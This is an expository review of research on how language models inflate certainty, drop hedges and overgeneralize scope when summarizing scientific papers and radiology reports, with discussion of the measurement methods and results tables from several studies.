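# How language models preserve or lose uncertainty and sources when they summarize evidence

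## What a summary can lose besides facts

People use language models to summarize scientific papers, medical reports, search results and records of past conversations. A claim in such a document usually comes with some indication of how sure its author is, how widely it applies and where it came from. A model can keep the claim but change or drop those indications, and someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice.

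In a chest X-ray report from a Boston hospital, the radiologist listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) among several possible explanations for an enlarged empty space behind the patient's breastbone. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Qwen3 (8B), a small model with openly available weights, attributed the space to COPD when it paraphrased this sentence. The paraphrase kept a disease named in the original but turned it from a possibility to investigate into a diagnosis, which, as Belem and colleagues point out, could push a clinician prematurely toward treating COPD.

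### Four parts of a claim

We can distinguish four parts of a claim. Its content is the situation it describes, which for the X-ray is an enlarged space and a disease that would explain it. Its expressed certainty is how sure the text sounds, whether or not the claim is true. Its scope is the range of people, times and actions it covers, which here is one patient on one occasion. Its provenance is the record of who made the claim, when, and in which document and passage.

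The Qwen3 paraphrase left the content and scope more or less intact but raised the expressed certainty. Belem and colleagues call this certainty distortion, meaning a change in expressed certainty between a source and a rewrite meant to keep its meaning. Inflation is an increase in expressed certainty, and deflation is a decrease. Earlier research on rewriting by language models mostly checked whether the source's meaning and factual claims survived, and the COPD paraphrase could easily pass such a check.

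The four parts can change independently, even in opposite directions. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) discusses a paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and the adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. In the popular version, parents talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. The scope widened from fathers and adolescents to parents and kids, and the content changed from a correlation to a cause. Yet the expressed certainty fell, because the paper was confident of its correlation and the popular version only speculated about a cause. Wührl and colleagues treat causality as a separate dimension, but it counts as content here because a correlation and a cause are different states of affairs. A single score for exaggeration would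 hide most of these changes. The example comes from human writing, where such changes are common. In 49% of the pairs that Wührl and colleagues examined, the news report or tweet was more general than the paper.

### Words that carry certainty and scope

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. English hedges include modal verbs ("may", "could"), adverbs ("possibly"), and verbs such as "suggest" and "appear". Radiologists also use phrases such as "cannot exclude", "suspicious for" and "most consistent with". Most hedges are short, and a small edit can usually remove them and leave the sentence grammatical. According to one source sentence in the experiments of Belem and colleagues, the happiness response to having a child "may be" strongest the first time; a Gemini model changed "may be" to "is" in its paraphrase. A Claude model also removed the hedge from a sentence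 about antibiotic prescribing, where specialty culture and peer influence "appears to be" important in the original and are important in the paraphrase.

A summary can make a claim sound more certain even when the source has no hedge to delete. For example, a model changed one paper's "We show" to "Our analysis proves". Counting hedges before and after would miss that change.

Different parts of a claim can also be uncertain. Wührl and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number ("approximately 50%"), about how widely a finding applies ("mainly observed for") and about whether it holds at all ("possibly associated with"). Dropping "approximately" often misleads a reader only slightly, but dropping "mainly" presents a tendency as a rule.

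*Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, under which a sentence expresses uncertainty if it explicitly expresses absent knowledge, insufficient knowledge or a lack of precision about something. This includes statements of a study's limitations, of variability in its findings and of conclusions that do not generalize, many of which contain no hedge. For example, "These results do not extend to patients over 75" is a flat assertion, but it qualifies a finding that may appear several pages earlier. A summary can omit that sentence without changing a word of the finding.

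Ningrum and colleagues point out that the same cue can have different meanings in different contexts. For example, "may" expresses doubt in "the patient may relapse" and permission in "the patient may go home". They also note that the doubt in a sentence need not belong to the person who wrote it. Scientists often report that earlier studies were inconclusive to introduce a result they are confident in. A summary that attributes this doubt to the scientists themselves misstates both its source and their confidence in the new result.

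*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) discusses three other devices that limit the scope of a claim. The first is the quantifier, such as "many" or "75%". Without it, a finding about a counted group becomes a generic, a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". Generics are vague, since "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. The second device is the past tense. "The treatment reduced pain" reports what happened in a sample, while "the treatment reduces pain" extends the result to the present and to people nobody studied. The third is describing a result without recommending action. "Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from cognitive behavioral therapy" is a description. "Doctors should recommend the therapy" is a further claim, which researchers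 may have deliberately avoided because their evidence was insufficient.

A restatement overgeneralizes when it applies a finding to more people, times or actions than its source did. Overgeneralization is easy to confuse with inflation, which overstates certainty, but a writer can widen a claim from 75% of the families in a study to families in general without sounding any more certain.

### Languages that require a source

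Writers in English can show where a claim comes from with "according to", "reportedly", a citation or a date. The words or citation that name a claim's source are its attribution. English grammar never requires attribution, but some languages require speakers to mark how they know something (Aikhenvald 2004). In Tariana, a North Arawak language, a speaker who says that the dog bit the man must add a suffix to show whether they saw the event, heard it, assumed it or learned of it from someone else. Linguists call this grammatical marking of information source "evidentiality".

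The same distinctions between sources of information recur across unrelated languages. Aikhenvald (2015), in *Evidentials*, lists six: seeing, perceiving by another sense, inferring from visible results, assuming on the basis of reasoning, reporting without saying who made the report, and quoting an identified source. In her example from Nheêngatú, a lingua franca of north-west Amazonia, someone who saw Aldevan leave tells his aunt *u-sú u-piniatika*, "he went fishing". When a friend later asks the aunt about him, she repeats the sentence and adds one word, *paá*, to show that she heard this from someone else and did not see him go. A model that summarizes a document is in the aunt's position, because whatever it states about the findings is also secondhand.

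Many languages have markers of this kind. In *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, part of the World Atlas of Language Structures, de Haan counts 237 languages with grammatical evidentials in a sample of 418. The count includes optional devices, such as one use of the Dutch verb *moeten* ("must"), so fewer languages require speakers to mark the source.

Both linguists distinguish the evidence for a claim from the speaker's confidence in it. Someone who only heard about an event can be convinced of what happened while an eyewitness is unsure. English expressions can combine the two. "Reportedly" indicates a kind of source and also makes the claim sound weaker, and Belem and colleagues count "according to" among the expressions that mark a claim as tentative. A summary that deletes one of these expressions can therefore lose both the source and the doubt.

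Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, applies the comparison to computer memory. An optional word is easier to drop than the contents of a required slot, so Kwon proposes that AI systems store what they learn in notes with fixed fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. The analogy is appealing but limited, because speakers must follow their grammar at every retelling, while a field lasts only as long as each later program keeps the format.

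### Fidelity, truth and calibration

A summary's fidelity, truth and calibration are easy to confuse. Fidelity here means keeping the certainty of the source, which a reader can check by comparing the two texts alone. Checking whether a claim is true requires knowledge of the world. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often such claims turn out to be true, so it can only be judged across many claims. For example, a forecaster who calls a hundred predictions "70% likely" is well calibrated if about seventy come true.

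A summary can be unfaithful to its source and still be true or well calibrated. Suppose that a radiologist writes "possibly COPD" in 100 reports, a model rewrites each one as "COPD", and later tests confirm the disease in 30 of the patients. All 100 rewrites are unfaithful, though 30 are true. They are also badly calibrated, because they sound certain but are right only 30% of the time. Now suppose that the tests confirm the disease in 95 patients. The rewrites are just as unfaithful, but 95 are true, and their confidence fits the facts better than the radiologist's caution did. The reverse is probably more common in science, where a faithful summary of an overconfident paper is overconfident too.

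A summary should stay faithful to its source even though an unfaithful one can be closer to the truth. In the invented case, the improvement is luck. The model had only the radiologist's sentence, not the X-ray or the patient, so it had no grounds for greater confidence. The case is harder when a model trained on a large literature summarizes a paper that claims too much. Toning the claim down might help the reader, but if the model doesn't disclose the change, the reader will think the paper made the weaker claim. A separate comment would give the same help without that confusion.

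Peters and Chin-Yee likewise judge summaries by how faithfully they represent the original text, and they did not assess whether the text's own generalizations were warranted. This makes large tests practical, because testers don't first have to determine whether the original claims are true, but it also means a good result is no evidence that the summaries are true.

### How and where compression happens

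A length limit forces a language model to leave things out of a summary. In one task, Belem and colleagues had models summarize academic abstracts, which averaged about 246 words, in a single sentence each. Qualifiers take up room and the main statement is grammatical without them, so they are easy to omit. But lack of room is only part of the explanation. When Belem and colleagues looked only at news-style rewrites within one word of the source's length, roughly half of the outputs from several models still sounded more certain than the source.

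Compression here means any step that shortens evidence for a later reader. It is abstractive when the system writes new sentences and extractive when it copies passages from the source. Copying preserves the wording of the selected passages, but the summary can still omit a limitation stated in another paragraph.

The most familiar kind of compression is the summary of a paper or report. A plain-language rewrite, such as an explanation of X-ray findings for a patient, is similar. It may not be much shorter, but it replaces technical vocabulary, including radiologists' standard hedging phrases. Compression is less visible in systems that search for documents before answering a question. Such a system may first shorten the retrieved passages, sometimes by removing the words that contribute least to reconstructing an answer, and a model then writes the answer from what remains. An AI agent,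 which is a model that carries out a task over many steps, also compresses information when it stores shortened notes in its memory to read in later steps or sessions. Kwon observes that developers tune these memory systems for token count, speed and retrieval quality, and that dropping words that do not carry the answer helps with all three.

When a system shortens retrieved passages or agent memory, the result goes first to another step in a program. A patient who doubts a simplified report can at least ask for the original, but an agent's user may not know that a compressed note exists.

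Every summary omits something, so omission is not in itself a fault. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broader statements can be useful, because generics can make complicated findings accessible and members of the public reasonably want to know what a result means for them now, beyond the sample that researchers tested. But they regard any departure from the original's level of generality as a problem when a user asks only for a summary of a given text. This baseline is sensible for measurement but seems too strict as a rule for writing, because some departures leave a reader's beliefs much as the original would have left them. It is more useful to ask which omissions change what a reader should believe.

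How much a summary loses depends partly on who is reading it. In tests by Belem and colleagues, one source sentence reports that 4.7% of patients on the anticoagulant otamixaban stopped treatment because of bleeding, compared with 1.7% of those on the comparison drugs. A model rewrote this as "significantly more" patients stopping in the otamixaban group and omitted both figures. Someone who wants to know which treatment caused more bleeding loses very little, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to know that the difference was three in a hundred.

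## How a change in certainty is measured

How often a model appears to change the certainty of a text can depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite 397 scientific sentences as news. A language model that compared each rewrite with its source found a change in certainty in 75% of them, while a classifier that scored each text separately found a change in 39%.

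### Counting hedges from a list

The simplest method is to count the hedges in the source and in the summary. This is easy to do and to check by hand, but the number of hedges is only a rough guide to how certain a sentence sounds. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, asked trained annotators to rate the certainty of scientific findings on a six-point scale. The ratings correlated with the number of hedges at 0.55, so the counts explained about 30% of the variation in ratings. The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses strong doubt but contains none of the hedges they counted. Counting also treats all hedges alike. If a model changes "possibly" to "probably", the claim becomes stronger but the count stays the same.

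Longer patterns help to some extent. Ningrum and colleagues' system, UnScientify, matches up to 89 patterns of words and grammar, then checks whether the rest of the sentence cancels the doubt, as in "no evidence to support this hypothesis". It labelled 81% of 975 sentences correctly, compared with 80% for the best trained classifier and 74% for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The test probably favoured UnScientify, because Ningrum and colleagues had found 880 of the sentences by searching for listed cues. It still missed "The study needs to be replicated in different settings using a larger sample size". Its main advantage is consistency. GPT-4, with its most accurate settings, changed its label for 98 of the sentences over three identical runs, while UnScientify gave the same labels every time.

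### Classifiers trained on ratings

Pei and Jurgens' annotators had an hour of training and several rounds of practice and discussion. Their agreement reached 0.67 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Pei and Jurgens used the annotators' ratings to train a classifier based on SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers. The classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratings, somewhat better than the hedge count's.

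The annotators also marked which aspect of a finding was uncertain. Overall certainty ratings were much lower when the doubt was about whether something happens at all or what people should do, but differed little when it was about a number or an extent. An overall score may therefore barely change when a summary drops a word such as "mainly".

Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, compared this classifier with four other methods on 949 sentences they had labelled by hand. The classifier did slightly better than an older neural network, and both did much better than a list of 540 hedges and than GPT-4, which rated sentences from 1 to 100. Only 50 of the sentences were labelled "certain", so the test mostly showed which methods can tell doubtful sentences from neutral ones.

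Detecting inflation often requires distinguishing a sentence that sounds fairly sure from one that sounds surer. To test this, Belem and colleagues had two language models make small edits to 400 scientific findings, producing versions that sounded more certain, less certain or about the same. One original began "These findings suggested the importance of" a liver process in a disease. A classifier from Pei and Jurgens, which rates how confidently authors frame a finding, gave it a 0.997 probability of being certain. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised this only to 0.999.

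A classifier that saturates in this way has almost no room to register an increase in certainty. Belem and colleagues also retrained the classifier design of Wührl and colleagues, whose original model was not public. It scores the difference between two texts from −2 to 2, and the median was −1.03 for the less certain versions but only 0.04 for the more certain ones. Such classifiers will undercount increases in certainty, which is a reason for some caution about Pei and Jurgens's finding that news reports sounded less certain than the abstracts they covered. However, that finding used their overall score, while the saturation tests used their classifiers for single aspects.

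### Comparing the two texts side by side

Replacing the classifier with a newer language model does not solve the problem if the model scores one text at a time. When Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano score each text separately on a scale from 0 to 1, it often gave the original and the edited version the same score, so they switched to comparing the two versions directly.

Their definition starts from an idealized quantity, c, the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference for one pair is

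δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ is inflation, a negative δ is deflation, and zero means that the rewrite preserved the source's certainty. The distortion rate, CD, is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It is the sum of CD↑, the share with inflation, and CD↓, the share with deflation. If 20 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources and 10 sound less certain, CD↑ is 20%, CD↓ is 10% and CD is 30%.

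Nobody can observe c directly, so a model, GPT-5.4 mini, estimates the sign and rough size of δ. It receives the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is the source. It reasons about the indications of certainty in each and chooses one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B. Because models can favour a text for its position, it judges every pair again in the reverse order. If both answers pick the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they pick different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

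Such conflicts arose in 7% to 18% of scientific pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the text. When Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review them, it labeled half as ties and could not resolve another third, so treating them all as ties seems reasonable.

An early test used the edited findings and gave the judge three possible answers instead of five. The judge recognized 99 of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. These cases were easy because the editors had often just added a word such as "definitely". Comparing the judge's answers with people's answers on ordinary rewrites is a harder test.

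Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people online, all with university degrees, and kept the answers of the 129 who passed their quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240, so each pair received about 11 ratings on average. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings. On average, a participant's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the mean rating of the other participants. The model's correlation with the human consensus was 0.47, higher than both the participants' average and the retrained classifier's correlation.

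### What a score means when people disagree

The participants agreed only slightly, with an α of about 0.25, far below the 0.67 that Pei and Jurgens reported. But the studies differed. Pei and Jurgens trained their annotators at length and chose sentences with a wide range of certainty. The participants in the later study received brief instructions and compared versions of the same claim, many of which differed very little.

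People do agree about larger changes. Three of the researchers labelled 150 of the edited pairs, and their agreement, on a similar scale, was about 0.74 for edits that changed the certainty and 0.22 for edits meant to preserve it. Much of the disagreement in the main study may therefore concern small differences that only some readers notice.

The judge's score is best read as an estimate of how a group of readers would react on average, and is a poor guide to how a particular patient or clinician will read a sentence. The comparison between 0.47 and 0.34 is also a weak test, because it shows only that the model can stand in for one randomly chosen participant, not that it can replace the average of eleven.

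Random errors by the judge affect the distortion rate (CD) more than they affect the balance between inflation and deflation. Suppose a model preserves certainty perfectly in 100 rewrites, but the judge wrongly reports an increase in 10 and a decrease in another 10. CD would be 20% instead of zero, but measured inflation and deflation would still be equal. A large surplus of inflation is therefore better evidence of real distortion than a high CD, provided the judge's errors don't favor either direction.

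That condition may not hold. Among 100 edited pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, the judge reported nine increases in certainty and four decreases. Thirteen cases are too few to establish a bias, and some of these pairs may have differed in certainty. But most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, and a judge biased toward reporting increases could account for part of such a ratio.

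CD also counts slight and drastic changes equally. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" answers, the distortion rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%, although four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. The lower rates are probably a better guide to changes that most readers would notice, but the small changes they leave out could still matter if a text goes through many rewrites.

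### Weaknesses of a model as judge

The people in the validation study saw only scientific sentences, but Belem and colleagues used the same judge for radiology reports. In one X-ray report, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". In the rewrite, it was difficult to determine whether there was fluid. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, but it is hard to see why. One odd rating is too little evidence to estimate the judge's error rate, but nobody has measured that rate against human readers of radiology reports.

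For whole documents, the judge must also match each claim in the source to its counterpart in the output before comparing them. Belem and colleagues checked this on 160 edited radiology sentences, which they also used to refine the judge's instructions. They had no similar set for academic abstracts, and they describe their document-level results as initial evidence.

The judge may also favour some of the writers because it belongs to the same model family. GPT models had some of the lowest distortion rates, and a GPT judge might not flag phrasing that it would have produced itself. Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with the retrained classifier, which is based on an older, unrelated model. In news rewriting, GPT-5.4 nano again had a lower rate than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 10. The gap could have shrunk because the classifier is insensitive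 to increases or because the GPT judge had favoured the GPT model. The check therefore supports the ranking of these two models more strongly than it supports the size of the difference. A judge from a third family would be a useful addition.

### Matching each hedge to a finding

Clinical documents often contain many findings with different degrees of doubt, and a summary can strengthen one while weakening another. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, therefore score each finding separately. Their benchmark contains 1,200 hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports, with 9,184 pairs of a cue and the finding it modifies. In "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism", the cue is "cannot exclude" and the finding is pulmonary embolism. Each cue belongs to one of five levels:

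1. Certain absent: "no", "denies", "negative for".
2. Probable present: "likely", "most consistent with".
3. Possible present: "may represent", "cannot exclude".
4. Indeterminate: "unclear", "equivocal".
5. Non-asserted, for something that a clinician wants to check: "rule out", "evaluate for", or a question mark.

A program extracts the pairs by fixed rules. It searches each sentence for about 90 cues, then looks for the finding after cues such as "no evidence of" and before cues such as "is indeterminate". If one cue applies to several findings, the program makes a pair for each. Medical software then identifies the exact condition and, where possible, links it to a code in a standard vocabulary, which helps the program recognize the condition under another name. Du and colleagues avoided using a language model for this step because the same kind of system would then have produced the reference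 answers and been tested against them.

Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged 82% of them correct on average. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.61 on Cohen's κ, another measure that corrects for chance. If the sample is typical, roughly 1,650 pairs in the benchmark have a wrong cue or a wrong finding, and a faithful summary could lose marks on them. The check covered only pairs the program extracted, so it doesn't show how many hedges the program missed.

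To see how the scoring works, suppose a hospital note contains ten findings with cues, and a model summarizes it as follows.

| Source | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Same level |
| No evidence of fracture | No fracture | Same level |
| Likely pneumonia | Probable pneumonia | Same level |
| Possible effusion | Effusion may be present | Same level |
| Cannot exclude pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism | Definite assertion |
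| Probable heart failure | Heart failure | Definite assertion |
| Possible atelectasis | Likely atelectasis | Partly toward certainty |
| Likely bronchitis | Possible bronchitis | Away from certainty |
| Kidney lesion, indeterminate | Not mentioned | Omitted |
| Evaluate for anaemia | Not mentioned | Omitted |

The target retained rate is the share of findings that the summary still mentions, in this case 8 of 10, or 80%. The other four rates use only those eight findings. The uncertainty retained rate is the share that keep their original level of certainty, which is 4 of 8, or 50%. The certainty assertion rate is the share that lose their cue and become definite, which is 2 of 8, or 25%. The partial certainty rate covers smaller moves toward certainty, and the over-hedging rate covers moves away from it. Each is 1 of 8, or 12.5%. Because these four rates ignore omissions, a reader who sees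 only the 50% could overestimate the summary, which preserved the original certainty of only 4 of the 10 findings, or 40%.

In this example the last four rates add up to 100%. In Du and colleagues' results, they add up to between 84% and 93%, and the paper does not explain the remainder. It also describes how the program finds a condition in the output but not how it decides the condition's new level. If the program uses the same cue list for this, patient-friendly rewrites may score worse than they should. For example, "You do not have pneumonia" contains none of the nine cues for absence, so the program might count it as a definite assertion of pneumonia. This could affect the results, since about a third of the pairs are statements of absence.

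The scale also has no level for findings that are certainly present. If a source says "pneumonia" and the summary says "possible pneumonia", the benchmark has no pair to score, because the source has no cue. The over-hedging rate therefore misses the most obvious kind of deflation, and its low values are weak evidence that models rarely add doubt. The order of the levels is also awkward, because a change from "possible pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" counts as a move toward certainty even though it turns a suspected disease into an excluded one.

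### Similarity scores and checklists

BERTScore, a common measure of similarity, matches the words of two texts according to their meaning in context. Du and colleagues found scores between 82% and 86% in all their tests, although the share of retained findings that kept their level of certainty ranged from 34% to 63%. Belem and colleagues used another similarity measure and found a median close to 1 even for sentences edited to change their certainty. A hedge is often one word in thirty, so two texts can match almost entirely when only one of them contains it. An entailment check should be better at catching inflation, because "may be" does not entail "is", but it would miss deflation.

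A checklist can include questions about certainty. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) have a model score each summary from 1 to 10 on 30 questions, six of which form a group about certainty. One asks whether the summary omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests", and another whether it turns a hypothesis into an established fact. A small neural network combines the group averages to predict whether human annotators considered the summary faithful. Those annotators judged faithfulness as a whole, so accurate predictions don't show that the certainty scores are right. Four of the six certainty questions ask only about overstatement, so a summary that added doubt to a firm finding could do well on those.

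## Summaries of scientific research

Press officers and journalists also overstate scientific findings, so the error rates of language models need a human rate for comparison.

### How often people exaggerate

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers they described. They counted any statement stronger than the paper's own as exaggeration. Advice was more direct or explicit than in the paper in 40% of the relevant releases. Of the releases about correlations, 33% made a stronger causal claim, such as changing "might increase cancer risk" to "increases cancer risk". Of those about animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the paper in applying the results to people.

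When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press releases that journalists worked from.

The rate of exaggeration found in press releases depends on who writes the release and what counts as exaggeration. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found that 23% of press releases from scientific journals gave stronger advice than the research paper and 21% made stronger causal claims. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the earlier study of university press releases with releases from 2014 and 2015, and found rates of 27% for causal claims and 21% for conclusions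 about people. The rate for advice was 51%, but the researchers doubt that measure because it can count an added warning as exaggeration. An example is a warning not to eat too much chocolate, added by a press officer to a release about a study that links chocolate to a lower risk of disease.

Wührl and colleagues measured certainty more directly, by having people rate scientific findings and the matching human-written news sentences or tweets on a four-point scale. The rating changed in 60% of the pairs. The news sentence or tweet was rated more certain than the finding in 33% of pairs, so it must have been rated less certain in about 27%. Many of these changes were a single step, such as from "somewhat certain" to "certain", and the raters agreed only moderately, so some of the changes are probably noise.

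### A test of ten models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether language models overgeneralize when they summarize research. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, finishing in March 2025. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. Half the abstracts came from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Nature*. The full articles all reported clinical studies. Two researchers labelled each source and each summary as "generalized" if its results included a generic claim, a present-tense claim or a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher labelled 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the first two.

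The models differed widely. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion, and how many of each model's summaries did when the prompt asked only for a summary.

| Text | Generalized, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
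| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 |

The largest excess over the originals in any condition was 73 percentage points, for LLaMA 3.3 when prompted to avoid inaccuracies.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That seems too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced only one generalized summary fewer than ChatGPT-4.5. They count ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralize because its result narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance, which Claude 3.7's narrowly missed. Neither result is significant under the stricter threshold they set for this analysis. But Claude 3.7 broadened 22 restricted abstracts and narrowed only 2 generalized ones, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

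One LLaMA 3.3 summary shows how several small changes can add up. The original conclusion was that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. In the summary, the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option". Changing "was" to "is" presents the result of one trial as a general fact. Changing "superior to placebo" to "effective" removes the comparison, and "safe" has no counterpart in the original sentence. The only original limits the summary keeps are the age group and the disease. It omits the two weekly doses, the 26-week period, the participants' other diabetes treatment and the finding that the drug did not affect body mass index.

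For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles, but the models' summaries were. The odds of a summary being generalized were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Odds here are the number of generalized summaries divided by the number of restricted ones, so this does not mean that models overgeneralized five times as often. If 30 of 100 expert summaries were generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would correspond to about 68 of 100 model summaries, a little more than twice as many.

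The combined figure also hides large differences between models. The paper's estimates imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when used through its API, and about 29 for DeepSeek. Claude was not part of this comparison. The experts are also a demanding standard, because the university press officers whom Sumner and colleagues studied would probably have done worse.

### Is broader wording a mistake?

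Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are less serious than the one in the dulaglutide summary. For example, ChatGPT summarized a finding that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of one kind as a claim that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would take the two versions to mean the same thing, but Peters and Chin-Yee scored this change the same way as the dulaglutide one.

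Verb tense seems to have determined much of the score. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee report how many summaries made each kind of change, and in every condition the number counted as overgeneralizing equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, both numbers are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo and 10 for Claude 2. This follows largely from the definitions, since generic claims are in the present tense and recommendations usually are too.

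The present tense is ordinary in much scientific writing. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 (54%) already contained a generalized conclusion, including 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. For the multidisciplinary abstracts, each older model produced between 83 and 91 generalized summaries, about the same as the originals. Nearly all the net broadening by these models was therefore in medicine, where leading journals prefer to report results in the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts, so their results provide little evidence about summaries of other sciences.

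In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects more broadly that the study detects departures from an abstract's wording but cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, while the discussion section is where scientists interpret their results and generalize from them. Readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation too.

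Peters and Chin-Yee answer with their baseline, that a summary should match its source's level of generality. The 54% figure does not undermine this, because a model that preserved the scope of every abstract would have scored the same 54%. The comparison with experts also counters part of Grawitch's objection. Full articles include discussion sections, and the experts had to condense them too, yet their summaries stayed close to the articles.

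Grawitch is right that the study does not show how often the broader wording would mislead anyone. There is good evidence that many models in early 2025 removed limits that medical authors had put on their results, but much weaker evidence about how many of those changes mattered. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, went further than the paper by calling the broader conclusions "inaccurate" in up to 73% of cases.

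Whether a generic misleads depends partly on the reader. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently, and warns that chatbots may summarize findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept.

### Changes in certainty

In the spring of 2026, Belem and colleagues tested more recent models for changes in certainty instead of scope. Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers, once as a paraphrase and once as a *New York Times* journalist would report the finding. The models also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, once as a paraphrase and once in simpler language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that a judge model rated as more or less certain than the source.

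| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes were slight, as the much lower rates of clear changes in news rewriting show. They also occurred after a single rewrite, and in radiology, repeated paraphrasing raised the rates further.

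The high distortion rates for news are partly due to its style. One source sentence began "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to make wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the opening to "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini and Qwen3 wrote "Researchers have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano left the sentence almost unchanged. Its low distortion rate may therefore come partly from rewriting less, which is good for fidelity but may not suit someone who wants a news article. News rewrites can also weaken a claim. One paper referred to the "remarkable efficacy" of a system for delivering ovarian cancer drugs, and Claude wrote that the system "shows promise".

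The models changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often than that of scientific ones, even though half of the radiology sentences came from a set that a classifier had rated as uncertain. Ordinary X-ray reports consist mostly of plain observations, so the rate for a typical sentence is probably even lower. Four of the five models distorted certainty less when simplifying a sentence for a patient than when paraphrasing it, but only the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

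### The direction of the changes

When Belem and colleagues combined the two tasks in each domain, models usually raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Two models were exceptions. On scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On radiology sentences, Llama 3.3 raised certainty only 0.6 times as often as it lowered it.

Models might raise certainty more often than they lower it simply because many of the source sentences are heavily hedged and have little room to become less certain. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the source sentences with the most certain quarter, which had little room to become more certain. In science, every model except Llama 3.3 raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain sentences but lowered it for only 10–35% of the most certain. In radiology,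 again with the exception of Llama 3.3, the models raised the certainty of 25–30% of the least certain sentences and lowered it for fewer than 16% of the most certain.

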